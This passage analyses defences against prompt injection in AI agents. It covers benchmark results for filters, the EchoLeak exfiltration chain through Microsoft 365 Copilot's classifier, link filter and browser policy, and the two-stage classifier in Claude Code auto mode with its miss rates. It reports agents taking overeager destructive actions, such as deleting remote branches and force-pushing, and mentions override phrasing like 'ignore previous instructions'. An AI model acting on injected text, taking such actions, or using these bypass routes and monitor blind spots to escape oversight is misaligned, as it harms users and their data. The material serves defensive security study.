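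AlignmentCheck accounts for most of the broken clean tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that one task in 1,000 contains an attack. Adding AlignmentCheck to Prompt Guard 2 would then stop about 0.06 more attacks per 1,000 tasks and break about 43 clean tasks, or roughly 750 broken tasks for each attack stopped. That could be acceptable for an agent that controls large payments, but hardly for one that sorts newsletters. Chennabasappa and colleagues recommend full alignment checks for high-security uses.

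The replay method affects both columns of the table. It counted a flag at any point in the run as a successful defence, even if the agent had already done some harm. But it also counted every flag on a harmless page as a failure, though a live agent might still finish its task without that page.

### Newer tests of Prompt Guard 2

The 2025 results cover older models and one type of attack. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) tested Prompt Guard 2 with two newer models, Gemma-4-12B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B. On AgentDojo, the filter cut the attack success rate to 41% of the undefended rate for Gemma and 49% for Nemotron, close to the 43% in Meta's test. On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which tool outputs also contain legitimate instructions that the agent must follow, the filter cut it only to 71% and 73% of the undefended rate.

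The effect of Prompt Guard 2's narrow scope is also visible on a third benchmark, InjecAgent, which has a base version of its attacks and an enhanced version that adds an explicit order to ignore previous instructions. With Nemotron, the filter lowered the success rate of the base attacks only from 26.7% to 24.7%, but it lowered the rate for the enhanced attacks from 33.7% to 0.2%. The added order makes the attacks succeed more often when there is no filter, but it also makes them much easier for Prompt Guard 2 to recognise.

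*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split between attack types in tests on AgentDojo, with 420 combinations of a user task and an attacker's goal for each type. It calls the filter PromptGuard and cites the LlamaFirewall paper for it, but doesn't give the filter's version or threshold.

| Attack | Success on Qwen3-4B, no defence | With PromptGuard | Success on Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | With PromptGuard |
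|---|---|---|---|---|
| IgnorePrev (orders the model to ignore earlier instructions) | 25.2% | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| InjecAgent | 25.7% | 0.0% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| ChatInject (imitates the chat format) | 46.2% | 0.2% | 30.5% | 0.2% |
| ImportantMsgs (poses as an important message) | 27.4% | 20.0% | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| ToolKnow (uses knowledge of the agent's tools) | 41.9% | 31.2% | 12.9% | 15.7% |

On Qwen3-4B, the filter reduces the average attack success rate from 33.3% to 10.3%, but no single attack type matches that average. An attacker who tried all five types would soon learn to use the last two. ImportantMsgs appears to be the attack in Meta's 2025 test, where 43% of its successes remained, compared with about three quarters here. A different threshold could explain the gap. On Llama-3.1-8B, ToolKnow's successes rose from 54 to 66. Unless this is chance, it shows that filtering can also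 change an agent's later steps in ways that favour the attacker.

### LivePI: a prompt screen and a tool gate

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested a running copy of OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines. The researchers installed it on a rented server and gave it a browser, accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, an invented user's files, and a real cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The 169 attacks arrived through seven channels and had five goals, such as turning off the firewall, forwarding a summary of private emails or sending cryptocurrency. A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and where possible the researchers also checked for real effects, such as a sent email or a completed transfer.

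Without the added defence, the attack success rate ranged from 10.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 15 attacks through group chats succeeded with all five models tested. OpenClaw labelled every group member's message the same way as the owner's instructions, while it labelled emails and web pages as tool results. A scanner set to read only tool results would therefore never screen the group messages.

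The defence has two main layers:

- The prompt screen runs before the model reads its input. It looks for fixed patterns in six families, including orders to override instructions, claims of higher authority and requests to send secrets elsewhere. It is a set of rules, with no trained classifier.
- The tool gate runs before each tool call. Its rules consider the tool, its arguments, any result from the prompt screen and whether the session has already touched sensitive data. It allows the call, sends it to a person for review or blocks it, and the strictest rule that applies decides.

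Zhao and colleagues included the screen because a gate acts only after the model proposes a tool call. By then, the model has already read the planted text, which may have changed its plan. The gate also checks only tool calls, so it cannot stop an injection that merely makes the agent give the user a false answer.

The screen, by contrast, misses attacks that don't need to instruct the model. In four of the attacks, a software package contained malicious code that ran when the agent loaded it, so the screen had no injected text to match. The gate could still stop the command that would load the package. Most of its rules are always on, whether or not the screen has flagged anything.

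With both layers, the attack success rate on GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 27.2% (46 of 169 cases) to zero. Zhao and colleagues did not report a run with only one layer, so their results don't show how many attacks each layer stopped or whether the two tended to miss the same ones. The four package attacks suggest that the gate stopped at least some attacks on its own.

The zero result is also specific to this test. Seven of the gate's rules were written for this environment and cover wallets, firewall settings, email and other resources the attacks targeted. The researchers say they are not claiming general protection. They also counted an attack as stopped if the gate sent it to a person, so this count depends on the person refusing it.

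Zhao and colleagues ran 123 harmless tasks from another benchmark, PinchBench, to measure how much the gate disrupts normal use. Of 899 tool calls, the gate sent eight to review and blocked one. But the custom rules did not cover many of the tools in those tasks, and the researchers expect more interruptions where an agent handles more sensitive resources. They did not report how many tasks the agent finished.

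### After a flag

Once a scanner flags something, the surrounding software has to respond. In LlamaFirewall's travel-agent example, a flag from Prompt Guard 2 removes the whole web page from the agent's input, while a flag from AlignmentCheck stops the agent. If CodeShield rejects code, the agent can revise it and try again. LivePI's defence can also annotate a risky tool output or replace a password in it with a placeholder.

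Deleting a flagged output removes the injection along with everything else in the output. The agent in He and colleagues' study may need an email's invoice number even if the same email contains an attack. With PromptGuard, only one of 420 ChatInject attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeded, but the agent finished 16.19% of the users' tasks. Without a defence, it finished 31.90%, although in some of those runs it also carried out the attacker's request.

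The filter can delete data the agent needs for its task, even when the agent would have ignored the injection. Under IgnorePrev, the undefended agent obeyed the injection in 106 runs, about a quarter of the total, and finished 193 of 420 user tasks. With the filter, no attack succeeded, but the agent finished only 82 tasks, partly because of these unnecessary deletions.

Dhouib and colleagues also report losses for Prompt Guard 2. Each cell gives the rate without the filter, then with it.

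| Agent and benchmark | Attack success | User tasks finished under attack | Clean tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, AgentDojo | 39.5% → 16.1% | 64.0% → 42.9% | 84.5% → 84.5% |
| Gemma, AgentDyn | 53.4% → 37.9% | 55.5% → 34.1% | 61.7% → 60.0% |
| Nemotron, AgentDojo | 11.7% → 5.7% | 39.9% → 35.2% | 48.5% → 49.5% |
| Nemotron, AgentDyn | 17.6% → 12.8% | 19.6% → 15.7% | 25.0% → 25.0% |

A test on clean tasks alone would have shown almost no drop in task completion. The drop under attack comes largely from correct flags, so a low false-positive rate does not prevent it. Scanners can also reduce completion of clean tasks. In He and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B finished 39 of 97 clean tasks without PromptGuard and 31 with it.

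Deletion may not fully explain why the agent finished only 16.19% of user tasks with PromptGuard. PIGuard, another filter in the same study, also discards the entire flagged output, but the agent finished 31.0% of user tasks with it under ChatInject. PIGuard let 1.4% of those attacks succeed. He et al. do not explain the difference in task completion.

Every attacked run in these benchmarks contains an injection, so an ordinary user would rarely see losses this large. But an attacker could exploit deletion to stop an agent's work without hijacking the agent, by adding an obvious injection to a document it needs.

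A more precise response would remove only the suspicious passage. The detector would have to locate that passage, and any part of the attack outside the deleted text would remain. LivePI's prompt screen records where each pattern matched, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this kind of removal.

Another option is to keep the content and add a warning. None of these studies measured a warning added only after content is flagged, but two tested a related method, spotlighting, which marks all tool outputs as untrusted. Spotlighting barely changed ChatInject's success rate on Qwen3-4B (46.2% to 45.7%), and attack success on AgentDojo with Gemma rose from 39.5% to 43.9%. Repeating the user's request after each tool output worked better on Qwen3-4B, where ChatInject's success rate fell to 17.4% and the agent finished 47.4% of user tasks, compared with 31.9% without a defence. With Gemma, the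 same method lowered attack success on AgentDojo only to 34.1%, so an operator would need to test it on the model in use.

Stopping the agent prevents any further harmful action, including actions that no scanner would have flagged. It also ends the user's task and cannot undo an email the agent has already sent. Asking a person to review the flagged action can save a legitimate task after a false flag, if the person is available and can tell which action is harmful. In LivePI's harmless workload, the gate triggered a review about once every 15 tasks, which seems manageable, but a person who approves nearly every request may eventually approve a harmful one.

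PIPETTE and RAISED both propose training the agent to ignore injections while still using the surrounding data. In PIPETTE, He and colleagues generate varied attacks and train the agent to check whether a tool output contains an attempt to redirect it and whether each planned action serves the user. Under ChatInject, their version of Qwen3-4B followed 1.4% of attacks and finished 58.1% of user tasks. In RAISED, Dhouib and colleagues train a copy of the model to respond to an injected text as the original model responds to the clean version. On AgentDojo, their version of Gemma followed 1.0% of attacks and finished 80.5% of user tasks.

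The developers ran these tests on their own methods, using attacks that did not adapt to the trained agent. In another test, He and colleagues let two automated attackers revise their text up to about 250 times per task, on 40 tasks where simpler attacks had already compromised an undefended model. The stronger attacker succeeded on 37 of the 40 tasks against GPT-OSS-20B before their training and on four after it.

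## EchoLeak: the controls behind the email filter in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could use one email to steal an organisation's data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. The researchers got past Copilot's injection classifier and the two controls behind it, a link filter and a browser rule that applied to every answer. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

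Microsoft's advisory describes the flaw in one sentence. Most of what is known about how it worked comes from its discoverers, particularly Ravia's (2025) *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. Reddy and Gujral's (2025) academic case study, *EchoLeak*, analyses public information and does not reproduce the attack.

### What Copilot could read, and who could write to it

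When a user asks Copilot a question, it searches the user's data for relevant material and adds it to the model's input (the context). The search covered the user's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Only employees could use Copilot, but anyone able to email an employee could put text where Copilot would search. Shared mailboxes, such as one for customer enquiries, add to this exposure. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) notes that Copilot can read any shared mailbox the user can access, and that these mailboxes can receive external email.

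Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" because the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything, although they did have to use Copilot. According to Ravia, the email entered the context when the search matched it to an employee's question, and the researchers' test email came up for questions on various workplace topics. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) instead describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background, in which case the attack would depend less on what the employee asked.

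The attack could leak anything in Copilot's context at that moment, including the conversation so far, the documents retrieved for the question, and details such as the user's name. The context held less than Copilot could search, but it would often include whatever the user was working on.

### The email's path through the controls

The first control was a classifier meant to keep indirect injections, which Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA), from reaching the model. It missed the researchers' email, whose instructions read as if they were meant for the employee. The design relied on injections looking different from business correspondence. The email scored below the classifier's threshold, but the score is not public, so it is unclear whether a lower threshold would have caught it. Ravia considers such emails inherently difficult to detect, though not impossible, and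 blames a shortage of realistic training data.

The miss also disabled a flag-dependent protection. Microsoft describes Copilot as ignoring compromised instructions in retrieved content once it has detected an attack.

Copilot next retrieved content using the user's own permissions, which covered both the email and the internal files. This access check was always on and worked as designed. It was meant to stop people from reading files they had no right to see, and was based on the assumption that reading one document could not affect what happened to another. That assumption fails when a language model reads the email and the files together, because instructions in the email can direct the model to use the files. Aim Labs calls this an "LLM scope violation".

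Copilot's answers could also mention their sources, which might have alerted the user to a strange email. But the model wrote those mentions, and the researchers' email got it to leave that email out. A warning that the model writes is a weak safeguard against an attack that controls the model.

The third control was an always-on filter that removed links to external sites from the finished answer, because a web address can carry data to the server it names. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation that the chat page turns into formatted text, links and images. The design depended on the filter recognising every link that the page would display, but the page displayed working links written in forms that the filter didn't recognise.

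A link containing stolen data would still have sent it out only if the user clicked. The filter had the same gap for images, which a browser requests as soon as it displays the page, so an image address containing stolen data would have sent that data out automatically.

The last control was the content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load each kind of content. It too was always on. Because the browser enforced it, the email could not bypass it by manipulating the model, and it did block images from the researchers' server. But the list included Microsoft domains with services that fetch outside addresses on request. The researchers first found such a service in SharePoint, which worked only if the victim accepted an invitation, and then one in Teams that required no action from the victim. The browser contacted Microsoft's service, which then contacted the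 researchers' server. The policy could prevent leaks only if data sent to an approved domain stayed there, a condition that also failed in Anthropic's Claude Cowork, discussed later.

The link filter and the browser policy followed fixed rules, so an attack that got through once would get through every time until Microsoft changed the rules. Multiplying the layers' failure rates would therefore give a wrong estimate of the protection. Aim Security's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that the team spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot. The extra layers probably made that search longer, but once it was over, the chance for anyone who knew the gaps that the later controls would fail after a miss was close to 100%.

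### The score, the repair and the customers

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public vulnerability record, includes two severity scores out of 10. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Both considered it a serious threat to confidentiality and easy to exploit over a network, without an account or any action by a user. Microsoft scored it higher because it also counted a small effect on data integrity and judged that the harm extended beyond the vulnerable component. The judgement about wider harm seems right, because an email from outside could expose internal files.

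The table separates what Microsoft has confirmed from what only the discoverers have stated. Microsoft's confirmations come from its advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, and from its statement to Goldman.

| Question | Confirmed by Microsoft | Stated only by the discoverers |
|---|---|---|
| What could happen? | An unauthorised attacker could obtain information over a network through "AI command injection" | One email could leak the most sensitive data in Copilot's context |
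| Which controls failed? | No details in the advisory | The classifier, the link and image filter, and the browser policy |
| When did Microsoft learn of it and repair it? | It had fully fixed the flaw by the time it published the advisory on 11 June 2025 | Aim reported it in January, Microsoft tried a first repair in April, and more problems emerged in May |
| Did anyone exploit it? | No, and no customers were affected | Aim knew of no affected customers, but thought most organisations had been at risk |

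Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to May 2025. Microsoft made it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The vulnerability record shows that its number was reserved on 9 April. This fits Gruss's account of a first attempt at a fix that month but does not prove it. Gruss considered five months very long for such a fix and attributed part of the delay to how new the problem was.

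Microsoft's advisory does not explain what the company changed. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from incoming external content, and the patches reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages. Stripping those links and images would close a known attack route, and restricting external messages would keep some attacks from reaching the model. Microsoft told Goldman that it was adding further layers of defence but did not name them.

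The advisory also doesn't explain how Microsoft established that nobody had exploited the flaw. Microsoft is in the best position to know, since the stolen data would have passed through its service, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. But none of Copilot's controls would have stopped someone else who found the flaw, so customers were safe because the researchers found it first and kept it private.

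### Microsoft's two kinds of defence

In July 2025, a month after the disclosure, Microsoft (2025) published *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*. The post does not mention EchoLeak, but it covers the same kinds of control. It divides them into probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic defences, which guarantee by design that a particular attack will fail even if the language model behaves unpredictably. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they are possible, but regards deterministic detection of injections as an unsolved research problem.

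Both main measures against the injection itself are therefore probabilistic. Spotlighting, the method from the previous section for marking tool outputs as untrusted, has three forms. The application can put random markers around the outside text, insert a special character throughout it, or convert it into an encoding such as base64. In each case, the application also tells the model not to follow instructions in that text, but the model may still follow them.

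Prompt Shields is a classifier that Microsoft also offers to developers. *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks* (Zarfati, 2024) introduced it as a defence against direct and indirect attacks. Microsoft trains it on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it.

The deterministic measures limit what a successful injection can do. Administrators can restrict which files Copilot may use, for example with sensitivity labels that keep it from summarising certain documents. Microsoft also blocks known ways of sending data out, including images in Markdown and some untrusted links. Where neither is enough, Microsoft relies on the user's consent. At the time of the post, for example, Copilot could draft an Outlook email, but the user had to approve and send it.

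Microsoft writes that it does not depend on blocking every injection, because it designs its systems so that a successful one has no security impact. EchoLeak challenges that claim because Copilot had fixed rules behind its classifier, as the strategy recommends, and the leak still happened. The rules could guarantee protection only against the forms of attack they covered. For example, a filter can reliably remove links written in one notation and still miss links written in another. An operator therefore has to check separately what a deterministic control covers.

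Ravia knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented the attack, but restricting files with labels would have reduced the loss. If a label had kept a confidential file out of the context, an injection could not have leaked that file through the answer. The attack would still have succeeded against everything else in the context.

Microsoft's later guidance places more emphasis on separating data. The undated guide *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed. It recommends giving agents only the permissions they need for a task and using information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts what untrusted data can influence. It also warns that multiple defences add complexity, delay and false positives.

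In July 2026, Microsoft added another detector, which can stop an attack before it reaches Copilot's context. *MC1422060* (2026), a Microsoft notice to administrators, announced that Defender for Office 365, the company's email security service, would quarantine messages identified with high confidence as injections before AI tools could process them. The feature is on by default, but only for customers with certain licences. The notice gives no estimate of how many emails Defender would catch that Copilot's own classifier misses.

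### One control that would have been enough

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025), a comment on the discoverers' report, describes EchoLeak as a combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one would have prevented the leak. Copilot would lose most of its value as an office assistant without access to private data, so the realistic choices are to keep attackers' text away from it or to block its ways of sending data out.

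One option is to keep external email out of any answer that uses internal data. This would have stopped EchoLeak before the model read the attack, however many ways Copilot had to send data out. But much office work involves people outside the organisation. An employee could no longer ask Copilot whether a supplier's latest offer fits the project budget, because the answer needs both the supplier's email and an internal spreadsheet. Reddy and Gujral suggest allowing external content when the user explicitly asks for it. That exception would make the attack possible again unless Copilot also excluded internal files and earlier parts of the conversation from the answer.

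The other choice is to stop data from getting out by having the chat page refuse to load any image or activate any link whose address the model wrote. Copilot's software could still link to the documents it had retrieved, using addresses from its own records. Users would lose web images and clickable external links in answers, but Copilot could still combine a supplier's email with an internal spreadsheet.

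This second control seems the better choice for Copilot as it was in early 2025. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send emails on its own, so the attack depended on a web address in the answer. The control would also avoid the errors in both of the output controls that failed. If the page could display only a short list of harmless elements, the control would not need to recognise every notation for a link. It also would not rely on approved domains never forwarding data elsewhere. Removing only the Teams service from the browser's list would have been a smaller change, but a user could still have leaked data by clicking a link.

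Reddy and Gujral compare eight possible measures in a table, but their prose is more helpful here. In one place they describe the table's entries as test results, although they ran no tests. They also mark restricting retrieval to internal content by default as failing against the zero-click leak, but in the text they argue that EchoLeak would fail by design if Copilot never used emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. The text is more convincing, because the model cannot follow instructions in an email it never receives.

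A later flaw in the same product is another reason to control how data leaves it. The Next Web reports that researchers at the security company Varonis found SearchLeak, a chain of bugs in Copilot's enterprise search that could expose emails and files after one click on a crafted Microsoft link. Microsoft has since fixed the bugs. The attacker's instructions arrived in the link, so excluding external email would not have helped. According to ThreatCluster's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data*, a summary of press coverage, the data left through Microsoft's search engine Bing, another trusted service that could contact an outside server.

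But data can now leave Copilot by routes other than the chat page. By June 2026, Microsoft (2026) was describing Copilot as able to send emails, create documents and update calendars. A rule about images and links would not stop an injected instruction to email a file to an outsider. The equivalent control would require the user to approve every message to an external address, which would interrupt them each time.

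## Claude Code auto mode: how its two classifiers are arranged

Asking users to approve each action protects them only if they read the requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs shell commands on a developer's own machine, and by default it asked for approval before doing either. According to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how many dangerous actions users approved. But Anthropic found that users paid less attention over time, and some turned off the permission checks.

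Auto mode replaces most permission requests with two detectors. An action classifier decides whether a proposed tool call may run, and an injection probe scans the text that tools return. Anthropic launched auto mode as a research preview. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces that auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August.

The March post gives four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. It may go further than the user would approve while trying to help, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour. It may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect. An injection may hijack it, or it may pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the action classifier for the first two because internal testing had produced examples of both. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's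 code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine.

### From a proposed tool call to a decision

To carry out such a request, the agent might read some files, edit one and then run the command that deletes the branches. Auto mode treats each of these steps differently.

Claude Code first compares a tool call with a built-in allowlist and the user's rules. Reading a file or searching for text cannot change anything, so those calls run immediately. A user can also set a rule that always allows a particular command, such as a code formatter. When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip the classifier. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules is incomplete.

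Narrow allow rules stay in force. In its configuration guide, Anthropic warns that such a rule can still approve a command with a destructive argument that the rule's author did not anticipate. The classifier never screens that command. Users can close this gap with a setting that suspends all their allow rules for shell commands, but this adds a short delay to each command.

Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a classifier check, because the developer can review and undo them with version control. This safeguard works only if the developer reviews the edits before the code runs. If the agent runs the code, the classifier checks the command and is instructed to judge what the agent wrote to the file as well. Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, also lists protected files that the exemption does not cover, including Git's internal data and the scripts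 that run when a shell starts.

Nearly everything else goes to the action classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. In March the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general language model working from a written policy. The policy lists trusted places, more than twenty kinds of action to block, and some exceptions. Under the policy, anything the agent decides on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it.

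The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it outputs only a yes or no on whether to block the command, without reasoning, and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If the output is no, the command runs. If it is yes, the second stage processes the same input with a different final instruction, to reason carefully. The second stage's decision is final, so it can clear a command that the first stage flagged. Anthropic expects auto mode to block the branch deletion, because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

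This arrangement saves time and money. Most calls need only the one-word answer, and the second stage can reuse most of the first stage's computation because the two inputs are nearly identical.

### The tool's output and the injection probe

The injection probe scans a tool call's output before the agent reads it. The probe covers web pages, shell output and responses from outside services. It also covers files the agent reads, even though the action classifier does not review the calls that read them.

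If the output looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning that the agent should treat the content as suspect and keep to what the user asked for. The agent still receives the whole output.

A warning keeps the data that the task needs, unlike the deletion in LlamaFirewall's example, so a false flag does little harm. But a correct flag may not stop the attack, because the agent may still follow the planted instruction. The March post gives no error rates for the probe or for how often a warned agent follows an injection anyway.

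### What the action classifier does not receive

Before each check, Claude Code removes the tool outputs and the agent's prose from the session record. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose because an agent can generate persuasive justifications for a bad action, such as a claim that the user approved it earlier. It removes the tool outputs because injections arrive in them. If a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address for "validation", and the agent tries to follow it, the classifier can block the command without receiving the file, because the user did not ask the agent to send passwords anywhere.

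Planted text can still reach LlamaFirewall's AlignmentCheck if the agent repeats it in its reasoning. Anthropic's design blocks that route, but the separation is incomplete because a tool call can include words that the agent copied from a web page.

The drawback is that the classifier often cannot tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Both cases look the same to the classifier. Similarly, the agent can check whether a code repository is public, but the classifier receives only the command, not its result. A safe action and a dangerous one can therefore look identical to the classifier, and lowering a threshold would not separate them.

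Anthropic tested two alternative inputs for the classifier on its set of real overeager actions. The classifier performed worse when it also received the agent's prose and the tool outputs, perhaps because the longer record gave the agent's framing more influence. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more information. When a command could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent, so a rule there against overwriting shared code guides both the agent and the classifier. But the file is often part of the project, and if the user downloaded the project from a stranger, the stranger may have written it. Anthropic guards against a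 similar risk by having the classifier ignore any of its configuration settings that come from a project's files.

According to the current documentation, tool outputs are removed from the checks that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review actions as part of the main model's requests.

### Error rates of the two stages

Anthropic tested the action classifier on three sets of tool calls. The first contained 10,000 real calls by its own employees' agents. The second contained 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third contained 1,000 generated attempts to send data out, many of them disguised.

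| Test set | What the rate measures | Stage one alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data thefts | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Stage one flags 93.4% of the overeager actions, and 83% are still blocked after stage two. Stage two therefore keeps about 89% of stage one's correct flags (83 ÷ 93.4) and wrongly clears the other 11%. On the synthetic thefts, it keeps 96% of the correct flags. It also cuts false positives by about 95%, from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 calls.

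Stage two checks only the actions that stage one flags, so it can add misses but can't remove any. Stage one had flagged about 61% of the overeager actions that got through (10.4 of the 17 percentage points) and 68% of the synthetic thefts that did, but stage two cleared them.

A hypothetical example shows why Anthropic might still accept this tradeoff. If 10 in 10,000 reviewed calls were dangerous, stage one alone would catch about nine of them and block about 850 harmless calls. The two stages together would catch about eight and block about 40. Missing one more dangerous call in exchange for about 810 fewer interruptions is reasonable, unless that call does something as damaging as deleting a production database.

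The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it corresponds to only nine misses in 52 actions, giving a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. The stage-one rate of 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 52, possibly because Anthropic averaged several runs. The increase between the stages is more certain than either rate, because clearing flags cannot reduce the number of misses.

The interval does not account for how Anthropic chose and used the 52 actions. Someone had noticed each of them, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch. Anthropic also used the set to tune stage one and compare input choices, which tends to make results look better than they would be on new actions. The miss rate counts only what the classifier let through, so a dangerous command that a user's own rule had already approved would be an additional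 miss.

The 0.4% false-positive rate is similarly ambiguous because the post does not specify whether the 10,000 real calls include file reads and project edits, which skip the classifier. If they do, the rate among the calls the classifier reviews is higher than 0.4%.

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number." It considers auto mode a large improvement for someone who had turned off all permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every request. It does not recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. Later tests on other sets of actions gave different miss rates.

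### Danger recognised, consent misread

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. In one example, the user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. The user had not mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier took that as approval for the new one.

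This helps explain why the reasoning stage adds so many misses. A force-push that the user requested and one that the agent chose can be the same command, so the classifier has to rely on the user's messages to tell them apart. To clear stage one's false alarms, stage two must look for signs of consent. If it accepts weak evidence of consent, it clears a dangerous action by the same reasoning that correctly clears harmless ones. Anthropic does not report how many of the consent errors happened in each stage, so this explanation is an inference.

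Anthropic tried to correct the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The current rules are more explicit about consent, though. A user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" is not enough unless the user also names the branch to overwrite.

Anthropic has added hard denials for data theft to the classifier's policy, and neither the user's consent nor an exception can override them. A user who wants to send the data has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This should prevent misses caused by misread consent, but the classifier still has to recognise that a command would send data out. Users who need a firmer guarantee for a particular command can write an ordinary deny rule, which Claude Code applies before it runs the classifier. The rule doesn't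 depend on a model's judgement, but it covers only commands that match it.

### After a denial

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the denial as if it were the tool's output, along with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. A false positive therefore usually leads to one retry. If every false positive ended the session instead, a 0.4% false-positive rate would give a session with 100 reviewed calls about a 33% chance of being cut short, assuming independent errors.

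But retries also give a dangerous action several chances to pass. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be 43% after three attempts and 98% after 20. Real attempts are not independent, since the classifier would probably judge an identical command the same way twice, but a limit on attempts is clearly useful.

In the March design, auto mode stopped the agent and brought in the user after three denials in a row or 20 in one session. If the agent was running unattended, Claude Code ended the run. The second stage makes the 20-denial limit practical. At stage one's false-positive rate, an agent doing only harmless work would reach 20 denials in about 235 reviewed calls, compared with about 5,000 at the combined rate of both stages.

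At either limit, an interactive session goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic has since relaxed the rule for unattended runs. An unattended run with no way to ask now blocks the action but lets the agent continue, so the limit no longer stops an agent that keeps trying.

Neither version affects an action that the classifier doesn't block, because the count rises only after a denial. The nine or so missed actions in Anthropic's test would each have run without adding to it. An action that stage one flags and stage two clears does not count either. An agent that deletes the wrong database on its first attempt may therefore finish the session with no denials. Restraining that agent requires a control that is always on, such as a sandbox that limits which files and servers its commands can reach.

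### Checks on subagents

Claude Code can start subagents that each take on part of a task. A subagent receives its instructions from the main agent in the place where a user's message would normally be. Anything the main agent tells it to do therefore looks authorised to a classifier that relies on the user's messages.

Anthropic addresses this by checking the task before the subagent starts, while the classifier can still compare it with the real user's messages. The classifier can refuse the task at that point. The subagent's tool calls then go through the same process as the main agent's.

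When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did, since an injection may have hijacked it along the way. If the classifier finds a problem, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, with a security warning at the top. The warning may prevent further harm, but it can't undo what the subagent has already done.

The later checks depend partly on the first. If the first check wrongly approves a task, the classifier inside the subagent will treat that task as the user's own request, which makes later misses more likely.

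### Whether the probe and the classifier compound

An injection has to evade the probe and then make the agent propose an action that the second layer classifies as safe and in line with the user's request. Because this classifier never receives the injected text, Anthropic considers it significantly harder to get past both layers than past either one.

The argument has a sound basis because the classifier always runs as a control behind the probe and the two use different evidence. Wording that causes the probe to err therefore cannot directly cause the classifier to err.

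The probe only adds a warning, so an injection it detects can still succeed if the agent follows the injection. The relevant failure rate for the first layer is therefore the share of injections that lead the agent to propose the attacker's action, with or without a warning, which the March post does not report.

The post also doesn't report how often the classifier misses the actions that follow from those injections. The 5.7% miss rate was measured on generated data thefts instead. The two layers may well miss some of the same attacks. When a planted instruction closely resembles the user's task, it is harder for the probe to recognize as an attack, and the resulting action is harder for the classifier to distinguish from something the user wanted. If, for illustration, 20% of injections got past the probe and the agent's own caution, and the classifier missed 5.7% of the resulting actions,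 about 1% of injections would succeed. If the classifier missed 30% of those actions because they resemble the user's request, 6% of injections would succeed.

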